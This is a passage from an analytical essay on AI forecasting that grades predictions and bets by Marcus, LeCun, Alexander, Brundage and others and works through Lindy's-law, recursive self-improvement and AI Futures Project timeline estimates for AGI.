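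The company has promised little in the short term. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it is starting with fundamental research and cannot release a product in three months. An early partner is Nabla, a health technology company, and LeCun also wants to work with manufacturers and robotics firms that have a lot of data. He gave no date for the first world model. At Brown in April, he said that within five years "at the very best" people might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he was still calling LLMs a dead end in July.

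Pascale Fung, who leads research and innovation at AMI, argued at a machine-learning conference in July that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative world models, according to *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. So far, the published experiments support an advantage in speed, but not in the length or difficulty of the tasks JEPA can handle.

The LeWorldModel paper appeared in the same month as AMI's funding announcement, but it should not be counted as AMI's first result, because it lists LeCun under New York University, with co-authors from Mila in Montreal, Samsung and Brown. The model also trains on one chip in a few hours, so it is no guide to what AMI could build with a billion dollars. AMI plans to release code openly. It can be judged by the strict standard LeCun described to Manyika, that an advance nobody publishes is not research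 because its inventors can too easily fool themselves.

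## Predictions and bets from each side

Many well-known predictions in this dispute lack a date or a clear test. Without both, forecasters can more easily fool themselves.

### Marcus's wall and LeCun's table

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". OpenAI's researchers had found "scaling laws", formulas that relate a language model's error in predicting text to its size, data and computing power. Marcus objected that these laws were only observations that might stop holding, and that predicting words isn't the same as understanding them. He also cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

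LLMs have since become much better at reasoning, so deep learning was far from its limits in 2022. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that his article was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Much of the article fits that description, and whether scaling can lead to AGI is still an open question. But the article also included the claim that deep learning might already be reaching its limits in 2022.

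Marcus's best evidence for symbols was a 2021 contest in *NetHack*, a game that creates a new dungeon each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries 3 to 1, and he suspected it won because nobody can memorise a dungeon that changes. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games count against this as a general rule, though ARC-AGI-3's games are much smaller than *NetHack*.

Marcus has done better with forecasts for a single year. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025, from Marcus on AI* (2025), he judged all seven of his predictions for 2024 to be about right, "with a possible asterisk" for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025 and that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Taylor graded the second forecast correct in *2025 in AI predictions*. In *Six or seven predictions for AI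 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct and rules out AGI in 2026 and 2027. This is a good record, but it is easier to predict that something dramatic won't happen within a year than to predict what will happen.

LeCun claimed more narrowly in 2022 that a model trained on text would not learn what happens to an object on a table when somebody moves the table. Leading LLMs now answer that question easily. He could reply that the question became well known and that many models now also learn from pictures. A correct sentence about a table also doesn't show that a model could control a robot arm pushing one, which is closer to what LeCun wants. But his forecast was about text, and he underestimated what a model could learn from it, as Lenat and Marcus did with their question about breathing cats.

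### Did bigger training runs stop working?

In May 2022, Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" At the time, scaling mostly meant larger runs of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) collected signs that scaling up models was no longer bringing worthwhile gains. The investor Marc Andreessen said in November 2024 that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the scaling laws as empirical observations that people should treat with some scepticism. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which had used 15 times as much computation as Grok 2 but still sometimes made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling.

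These are remarks and anecdotes that a critic selected, and none of them measures how much the extra computation helped. They are also compatible with the scaling laws. In OpenAI's 2020 formula, the error in predicting text falls roughly as

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

where *C* is the computation used in training. Fifteen times as much computation therefore lowers the error by only about 13% (15^(−0.05) ≈ 0.87). The formula doesn't say which new abilities a model gains from that. So the law could hold exactly while the people paying for the computers were disappointed.

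The companies then put more effort into reinforcement learning and into letting models reason for longer before answering. If "scaling" means pretraining alone, this change supports Marcus, and so do the ARC-AGI-1 results, where much larger LLMs made little progress until they also used extra computation on each puzzle. But pretraining was still useful. In 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of a new run that better pretraining "makes all the other steps much easier", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

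In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) looks back at a more careful forecast from the scaling side. In March 2025, he predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, and better software around the models would all keep producing progress through 2028, and so far they have. His forecast is compatible with Marcus's claim that pretraining alone was not enough, since it also relies on three other sources of progress.

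### Musk, Amodei and Altman

Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, which Taylor grades "mostly false". Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor also grades this false, and rejects a simple count of lines of code as the measure.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the forecast about agents as missed. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, agrees that nothing like Claude Code or Codex appeared for work other than programming. In one example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. But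 "missed" is a little harsh, since Altman said only that agents might join the workforce, and programmers did get useful ones.

Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI has no deadline, so nobody can prove it wrong. Even if OpenAI does build AGI, it will be hard to tell whether the company already knew how in January 2025 or worked out an essential part later.

### The words have stretched

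Reinforcement learning makes predictions about "scaling" hard to score, because Amodei and Marcus define the word differently and can both claim to have been right about the same models. Amodei means a family of general methods that improve with computation. He can say reinforcement learning was always included, because rewards were already on the list he dates to 2017. Marcus means more data and computation for the methods of 2022. He was attacking the slogan "scale is all you need", which he declared finished in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*.

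"Neurosymbolic" is defined just as loosely, as Marcus's use of it for Claude Code shows. His Nautilus article already counted AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as hybrids, so he hasn't simply widened the definition since then. He also wrote there that embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses for words, "look remarkably like symbols", though he regards processing symbols by algebraic rules as a separate and more important matter. But with a definition this broad, his forecast that hybrids would succeed was almost certain to come true once companies let their models run code.

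Each side could make a better prediction by naming the part it thinks matters and predicting how a system will perform without it. For example, Marcus could predict that a model without tools will still fail at a certain kind of problem in 2028, even with 100 times as much training computation.

### Alexander's bet on pictures

In June 2022 the image generator DALL·E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and some lipstick, but it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on the fox. This difficulty with combining parts correctly is a problem of compositionality. The blogger Scott Alexander expected such problems to go away within "a few months". A reader called Vitor replied that solving them would require an internal world model. They bet $100 on five prompts:

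1. Stained glass: a woman stands in a library, and the raven on her shoulder has a key in its beak.
2. Oil painting: inside a factory, a man looks at a cat wearing a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. 3D image: an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer inside a cathedral holds a red basketball.

Alexander would win if, on 1 June 2025, the best generator got at least three prompts right in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

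Scott Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he thought it had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. After his readers objected, Surge AI, which employs people to rate AI output, had ten raters judge each picture. Nine accepted the best cat picture, but they split five to five on the best llama, partly because the supposed bell looked like a globe. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Other raters noticed that the cat prompt doesn't make clear who should be wearing the hat. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

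| Date | Image generator | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 by Alexander's count, 1 by Surge AI's |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 by Alexander's count, 4 by a reader's |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Forecasters also expected the bet to end sooner. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) records a 90% forecast that Alexander would win in 2023, but he didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that the judge, a writer known as Gwern, agreed in 2025 that Alexander had won.

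The terms were lenient. A generator that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of passing any given prompt and about a 77% chance of winning the bet. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, drawing all five pictures correctly on the first try. A generator with a one-in-ten success rate would do that once in 100,000 attempts.

Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepts that Alexander won his bet but denies that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. He argues that developers could have trained on the prompts, which had been public for three years. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander also found one when he asked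 for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. Alexander compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

Alexander was right about the outcome, but the "few months" took about three years. Vitor was wrong that the problem would last, but he may have been right about what solving it required, because the pictures don't show whether GPT-4o has an internal world model. In the next bet, the judge should keep the prompts secret and measure how quickly accuracy falls as the number of objects grows.

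### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a much broader bet with Marcus in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. A system may be tailored somewhat to each task, using about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems don't count. A panel of judges will decide the outcome, which may take months.

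At these odds, Brundage should expect to make money only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). On Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only 17%, and *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* gave him 14.5%. At least the second forecast predates the progress of 2026, since the same page still treated the arrival of AGI in 2025 as an open question.

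Nobody seems to have formally tested the ten tasks, so their status in late 2026 has to be judged from indirect evidence, and the right-hand column is provisional. Some of that evidence comes from Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which scores a set of forecasts in August.

| Task | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | No direct test | Open |
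| Do the same for a new novel | Taylor thought AI could "perhaps" do this by the end of 2025 | Probably close |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Must match the length and quality of *New York Times* obituaries | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, but Claude Fable took about 50 hours to finish *Pokémon FireRed* | Partly met |
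| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | No direct test | Open |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Coding agents fix most benchmark bugs, which is much easier | Open |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Planned Obsolescence still calls AI agents' writing poor | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The same weakness | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | OpenAI's mathematical results, if mathematics counts | Disputed |
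| Turn proofs from the literature into a checkable formal version | OpenAI has Lean versions of many of its model's own proofs | Close |

A later amendment to the last task requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, but only for proofs that rely on results in or close to existing formal libraries. On the games task, Planned Obsolescence reports that agents with a specialised harness won six of ten runs of the card game *Slay the Spire 2* at the easiest level and none of 21 at a harder one.

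Even if AI does all seven of the other tasks, Brundage still needs it to produce a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery. The discovery now looks the most likely of the three, though in 2024 it might have seemed the hardest. His bet could therefore depend on whether the judges accept a solution to a famous problem in mathematics as a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery.

If AI fails both writing tasks, Marcus's opponent needs it to succeed at all eight of the others. If each has an independent 90% chance of success, he has a 43% chance of winning (0.9⁸). The real chance could be higher, because one better model would help with many tasks at once, but 90% is generous for some tasks, given requirements such as "reliably" and "bug-free". Marcus is probably still the favourite, though less clearly than the forecasts of 17% and 14.5% suggest.

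### Does a good explanation lead to good forecasts?

Published reviews of AI forecasts seem to contradict each other. Taylor found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, and by September 2026 AI Forecast Ledger listed only one of five settled forecasts as correct, the one predicting a gold medal at the IMO. But Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026, almost everyone except the heads of AI companies had underestimated AI.

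Taylor and Todd differ partly because they collected forecasts from different people. Taylor notes that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future. Todd mostly compares groups of experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public who answered the same numerical questions. His sample is less biased towards dramatic claims, but his questions include several benchmarks in mathematics and coding, where progress was fastest. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd says they were right.

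The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, a prediction Taylor marks as false. OpenAI proposed a Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. If mathematicians accept it, McLau's prediction was about nine months too early and the survey's median about 28 years too late.

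Marcus did badly here as well. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2025 that AI systems would probably become "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Todd reports that Marcus called a forecast by Schmidt about mathematics, probably this one, "pure fantasy". Yet in February 2025 Marcus had explained that reasoning models did well in mathematics and coding because developers can generate huge amounts of training data in these subjects and check it automatically. His explanation was right and should have made him take Schmidt more seriously.

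Todd's own forecasts relied more on trends than on a theory of reasoning. They were too cautious because he often set them halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Extrapolating a trend would have produced a better forecast than Marcus's explanation did, but no one could have used it to predict that AI would be worse at writing screenplays than at proving theorems.

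Marcus expected the new training methods to work less well on open-ended problems, where nobody can check answers automatically, and the weak writing AI models produced in 2026 fits this prediction. The weak writing is less clearly evidence for his case for symbols, because a dull screenplay's problem isn't usually that it breaks a logical rule.

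## What a need for a new paradigm would mean for AI timelines

Suppose Marcus, LeCun and Sutton are right that LLMs will never become AGI, however large they grow. Many people conclude that AGI must then be far off. One version of this argument, from 2022, used computer code as its example. Python has an exact grammar, and in 2018 its designers proposed a new kind of expression. A programmer could look up the grammar and see at once which uses were legal, but a language model trained on older code could not. The argument went on roughly like this:

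1. Deep learning imitates what symbolic systems produce without containing such a system, so it struggles with planning and creativity.
2. Adding symbols, whether learned or built in, doesn't seem to be enough either.
3. So there will be no AGI by 2043.

The example is weaker now that a coding agent can run an unfamiliar expression and see whether it works. But even if the other two steps were true, the last wouldn't follow without another premise, that people will take more than 21 years to find and develop something better. Nothing in the argument supports that premise.

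Researchers sometimes develop a missing capability quickly. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, anyone who said that larger LLMs alone wouldn't solve ARC-AGI-1 was right, but o3 solved most of the puzzles about two years later. This is only weak evidence about how soon a new paradigm could arrive, since o3 was arguably an improvement within the existing one.

### Alexander's waiting-time rule

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that LLMs can't become AGI and asks how much would have to change. He pictures AI methods as an evolutionary tree. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun would keep deep learning but replace the transformer, which dates from 2017. Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. That might require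 an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *T* years will probably last about *T* years more. In its exact form, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is

*P* = *t* / (*T* + *t*)

Suppose today is equally likely to fall at any point in the transformer's time as the leading method, which began nine years ago. Then there is a 50% chance that today falls in the second half of that time, with less than nine years left, and a 25% chance that it falls in the last quarter, with at most three years left.

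| Era | 25% chance of ending within | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (9 years old) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (16 years old) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

So even someone who thinks AGI needs an advance as large as deep learning should give a 25% chance that it comes within about five years. Alexander notes that people who trust LLMs expect AGI in about the same time.

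The last column is less helpful to him. By the same rule, there is a 25% chance that the next advance like the transformer takes more than 27 years, and the same chance that the next one like deep learning takes more than 48. The rule is a good reply to people who are sure that AGI is decades away, but not to someone who thinks the missing advance will probably take more than ten years, because the rule implies a 62% chance of that for an advance like deep learning.

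### How much the rule can tell us

The rule can't fail a check against history. Alexander's list of landmarks has a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron (1967) and modern deep learning (2010). Suppose that on every day of that gap somebody had given a 50% chance that the remaining wait was shorter than the time already past. The remaining wait was longer until the middle of 1988 and shorter after that, so the forecast would have come true on half of the days, exactly as a 50% forecast should. The same would be true of a gap of any length.

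The rule achieves this by using only one date. In 1976 it would have given a median wait of nine years for the next landmark, the same as it gives today for the transformer's successor, but the actual wait was 34 years. Anyone who knows something relevant about the field should be able to do better.

The estimate also depends on the choice of landmark. Dating deep learning to 2012 instead of 2010 changes the median only from 16 years to 14. But if the missing advance is as large as the multi-layer perceptron, the formula gives a 25% chance that it arrives within about 20 years, and a median of 59 years. If it is only as large as the step to reasoning models, which Alexander dates to 2024, the formula gives a 25% chance within eight months. The formula can't be used to work out how large the missing advance is, which is most of what Marcus, LeCun and the scaling laboratories disagree about.

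An era can also end without anyone finding what AGI needs. If someone invented a network that did everything a transformer does at a tenth of the cost, it would replace the transformer, but Sutton would still object that it didn't learn while in use.

AGI may also need several advances, as LeCun expects. If advances of a given size come at a steady but unknown rate, the chance of getting *k* of them within *t* years is

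*P* = [*t* / (*T* + *t*)]ᵏ

| Advances needed | Each as large as the transformer: 25% / 50% chance within | Each as large as deep learning: 25% / 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 9 years | 5 / 16 years |
| 2 | 9 / 22 years | 16 / 39 years |
| 3 | 15 / 35 years | 27 / 62 years |

Going from one advance to two triples the 25% points, which are the numbers Alexander's argument relies on. The formula stays the same even if people look for all the missing pieces at once, as Alexander could reply they would, provided the searches are independent and each follows his rule. This is because all *k* must still succeed.

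Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries come first. He answers that fields also gain researchers over time, which keeps the gaps between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained researchers unusually fast. He therefore calls the rule "a useful upper bound" on the wait for a new paradigm.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) supports the first half of this answer. It cites research showing that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, and it reports estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year. That growth can't last, since tripling every year for seven years would multiply the staff by more than 2,000. Unless AI systems do the extra work, the gaps should eventually get longer, and then the rule is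 not an upper bound.

### Writing knowledge, designing an architecture, scaling it

"A new paradigm" can involve three kinds of work, which take very different amounts of time.

Writing down knowledge is slow but predictable, because the labour grows with the number of facts. Cyc took about 2,000 person-years. But none of the main critics of LLMs wants to repeat Cyc, so it is a poor guide to how long a replacement would take.

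Designing an architecture takes far fewer people, but nobody can predict how long it will take. LeCun tried to predict video for about ten years before settling on JEPA, and robots that use it still handle only short tasks. More funding would pay for more attempts, but those attempts might not produce the right idea.

Scaling is expensive, but it is the most predictable of the three. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander says most of that time went on scaling up, which companies wouldn't have to repeat because they already have the computers. Some support for this comes from an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments, so a company that believed in a new architecture could test it at scale without first building a data centre.

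However, a new architecture has to suit the chips that companies own. Dubach argues in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that the transformer beat its predecessors because it could do many calculations in parallel on graphics chips, and that a design with twice the benchmark score but three times the running cost would lose. Similarly, slow code could cancel most of the theoretical advantage of the equivariant networks in the collision experiment.

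Some good ideas are also hard to recognise in small experiments. Vision transformers, for example, looked worse than convolutional networks until researchers trained them on far more images. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better pretraining algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models but 2.5 a year for the largest. A laboratory that drops every idea that fails a small test may therefore drop the one it needs, but testing every idea at full size would be prohibitively expensive.

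How much would carry over depends on what replaces LLMs:

| Replacement | Chips | Data | Main missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with some layers replaced | Carry over | Carries over | Little |
| Marcus's hybrid | Carry over for the network; symbolic search often runs on ordinary processors | Text carries over | A way to learn the abstract knowledge he wants |
| LeCun's world models | Carry over | Video is plentiful, but recordings that include a robot's actions are scarce | Planning over long periods |
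| Sutton's agent | Probably carry over | Human text matters much less | A network that keeps learning while in use |

The replacement in the first row has already begun. In a transformer, attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Some newer models use attention in only some layers, while the others pass along a running summary, which takes less computation. Dubach cites Jamba, which has seven summary layers for each attention layer, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which has three. Developers of today's models could switch to such designs with little delay.

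Sutton's agent would disrupt far more. A company now trains one set of weights and serves millions of customers with it. If the model learned on the job, each customer would need a separate copy. A reader of Astral Codex Ten points out that customers would also have to start over whenever the developer released a better version. An agent that learns in the physical world would also need time to gather experience, because adding chips doesn't make physical events happen faster.

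Alexander also argues that the laboratories have no reason to take such risks while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try proposals they already have, before progress resumes from the same point. That is plausible for a new kind of layer. For world models, his prediction assumes that one of the existing proposals works at scale, and JEPA has not yet been shown to do so. A company would also have to combine the world model with an LLM, or it would lose much of the knowledge stored in the LLM.

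### Could LLMs find their own successor?

Sam Altman told students at Stanford in February 2026 that he bet there was "another new architecture to find" that would improve on transformers as much as transformers had improved on recurrent networks. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, published in March, Marcus took this as a retreat from Altman's earlier claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

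But someone can expect a better architecture without thinking AGI needs one. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), Altman also told the students that the sophomores among them would "graduate into a world with AGI in it", which means around 2028. He suggested using AI to look for the breakthrough. If that works, LLMs only have to become good enough at research to help people find it, even if they never become AGI themselves.

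Cunningham and colleagues ask when this kind of feedback would make progress keep accelerating by itself, without more human researchers or training compute. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research into better algorithms. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Progress accelerates by itself if

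(return to research) × (research gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They estimate two of the three factors from existing data:

- **Return to research: about 1.** The efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- **ECI points gained from better algorithms: about 6.5.** This is the gain when training becomes about 2.7 times as efficient.

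Each ECI point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. To estimate the actual figure, the researchers compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and the researchers think the staff were probably exaggerating. The researchers conclude that the loop is still too weak, though it seems to be getting stronger.

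This result is fragile. In another estimate from the same paper, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. The return to research is then about 2.1, and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% gain per point. If Claude only doubled the staff's speed, however, the gain would be 4%, below either threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

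How soon a new paradigm arrives depends more on how much AI speeds up the relevant kind of research than on the average speed of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with architectures, which are expensive to test. Suppose training has two necessary stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times cheaper reduces the total cost by a factor of 1.8. Making it 100 times cheaper raises the factor to only 1.98, and no further improvement to that stage can bring the factor to 2. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall because AI can't improve the other stage.

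Dubach's examples of AI doing AI research fit this expectation. AutoResearch, a short program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has an agent change the code that trains a small language model, run a five-minute experiment, check the result and repeat. The agent found about 20 improvements that also worked in larger models and together reduced training time by 11%. However, an architecture that helps only at scale could fail every five-minute test. Cunningham and colleagues do allow that a system built to raise benchmark scores could, by luck, discover an algorithm that learns quickly while in use.

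Newer evidence suggests that research has already sped up. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and published their findings on 5 November 2026. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives their range as about 1.3 to 3 times and reports that they saw no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most here. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

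If the search for new paradigms also went twice as fast, the waits in Alexander's rule would halve, and the chance of a successor to the transformer would reach 25% after 1.5 years and 50% after 4.5 years. If it went 1.3 times as fast, the waits would be 2.3 and 6.9 years. However, METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, where AI research should help most. Progress on those tests could be twice as fast even if the search for new architectures barely sped up.

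### An illustrative calculation

People who disagree about LLMs can still combine their views. Let *p* be the probability that scaling existing methods is enough for AGI. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance of AGI within *t* years if it is enough, and *N*(*t*) the chance if it isn't. The overall chance is

*P*(*t*) = *p* · *S*(*t*) + (1 − *p*) · *N*(*t*)

The formula averages probabilities for a fixed date. Averaging the dates themselves would be a mistake, because someone torn between 2030 and 2070 may not think 2050 is likely.

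The inputs in this example are invented. If scaling is enough, the chance of AGI is 65% within five years and 90% within 15. If it isn't, there are two cases, both based on Alexander's rule with two years added for scaling up:

- **Easy replacement:** AGI needs one advance as large as the transformer. *N* is 25% within five years and 59% within 15.
- **Hard replacement:** AGI needs two advances as large as deep learning. *N* is 2% within five years and 20% within 15.

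| Probability that scaling is enough | Within 5 years, easy | Within 5 years, hard | Within 15 years, easy | Within 15 years, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57% | 52% | 84% | 76% |
| 50% | 45% | 34% | 75% | 55% |
| 20% | 33% | 15% | 65% | 34% |

Confidence in scaling (*p*) strongly affects the estimated chance of AGI within five years. Over 15 years, the estimate of someone who doubts LLMs depends more on how hard LLMs are to replace. If *p* is 20%, the chance of AGI within 15 years is 34% if the replacement is hard and 65% if it is easy. If the replacement is easy, raising *p* from 20% to 80% adds only 19 percentage points.

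The table also shows why firm sceptics can't ignore the next few years. With *p* at 20% and a hard replacement, the five-year chance is still 15%, and 13 of those 15 percentage points come from the possibility that the sceptic is wrong about LLMs.

The calculation treats *S* and *N* as unrelated, but they probably aren't. LLMs should help a lot in finding a replacement if they fall just short of AGI, but may help very little if they fall short because they are bad at original research.

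### What the published forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts. Its milestones concern AI research and don't require AI to match people at everything. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

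In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. For the simplest version, Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled engineers' speed, that the gain above normal speed would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives a date of about May 2028. If each doubling took ten months, the date would be early 2030.

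This extrapolation has no separate term for a missing paradigm. If coding agents levelled off at a speed-up of five times because they couldn't learn on the job, the extrapolation would be wrong. AI Futures Project forecasters allow for such possibilities by adjusting the result. Eli Lifland lengthened his forecast to account for data shortages and unknown flaws in the model. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. That leaves a 20% chance that automating even coding takes longer than eight years.

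Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their timelines a lot after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, largely agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%.

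| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2026 | AGI | By about 2028 | He gave no model |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 | AI can automate the whole research process |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | METR's estimate is right, and nobody deliberately slows development |
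| Zvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Nobody limits the pace |
| Experts in a METR study, August 2025 | Threefold faster growth in effective compute | 20% by 2029 | They answered before the progress of 2026 |
| Superforecasters in the same study | The same | 8% by 2029 | The same |

Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Cunningham and colleagues report both the Clark forecast and the METR study. The dates in the table can't be compared directly because the events are too different. For example, a superhuman AI researcher might still need anywhere from weeks to years to find the method that leads to AGI.

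Most people who say a new paradigm is necessary give no date for it. Transformer reports that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Nobody can predict when research will produce a discovery, but the big computers should shorten the stage that follows one. Most respondents to the 2025 survey of AAAI members thought AGI would need a large amount of symbolic AI, but that doesn't settle the date either, because someone could give that answer and expect the right hybrid next year. LeCun comes closest to giving a timetable. He hopes that within five years people might, at best, agree on a good path.

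Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a more specific objection. Readers of Astral Codex Ten summarise his view as saying that a system that learned by imitating people can't become one that keeps learning for itself. One of them quotes Byrnes as saying he believes that no change to the later stages of LLM training would fix this. Another reader replies that LLMs already learn from trial and error during reinforcement learning, and that companies stop the learning before release mainly because doing so is practical and cheaper. That reply shows that LLMs can learn by methods other than imitation, but not that they could keep learning for years as a person does. Even if Byrnes is right, his argument, like the one from 2022, lacks a premise about how long the alternative will take.

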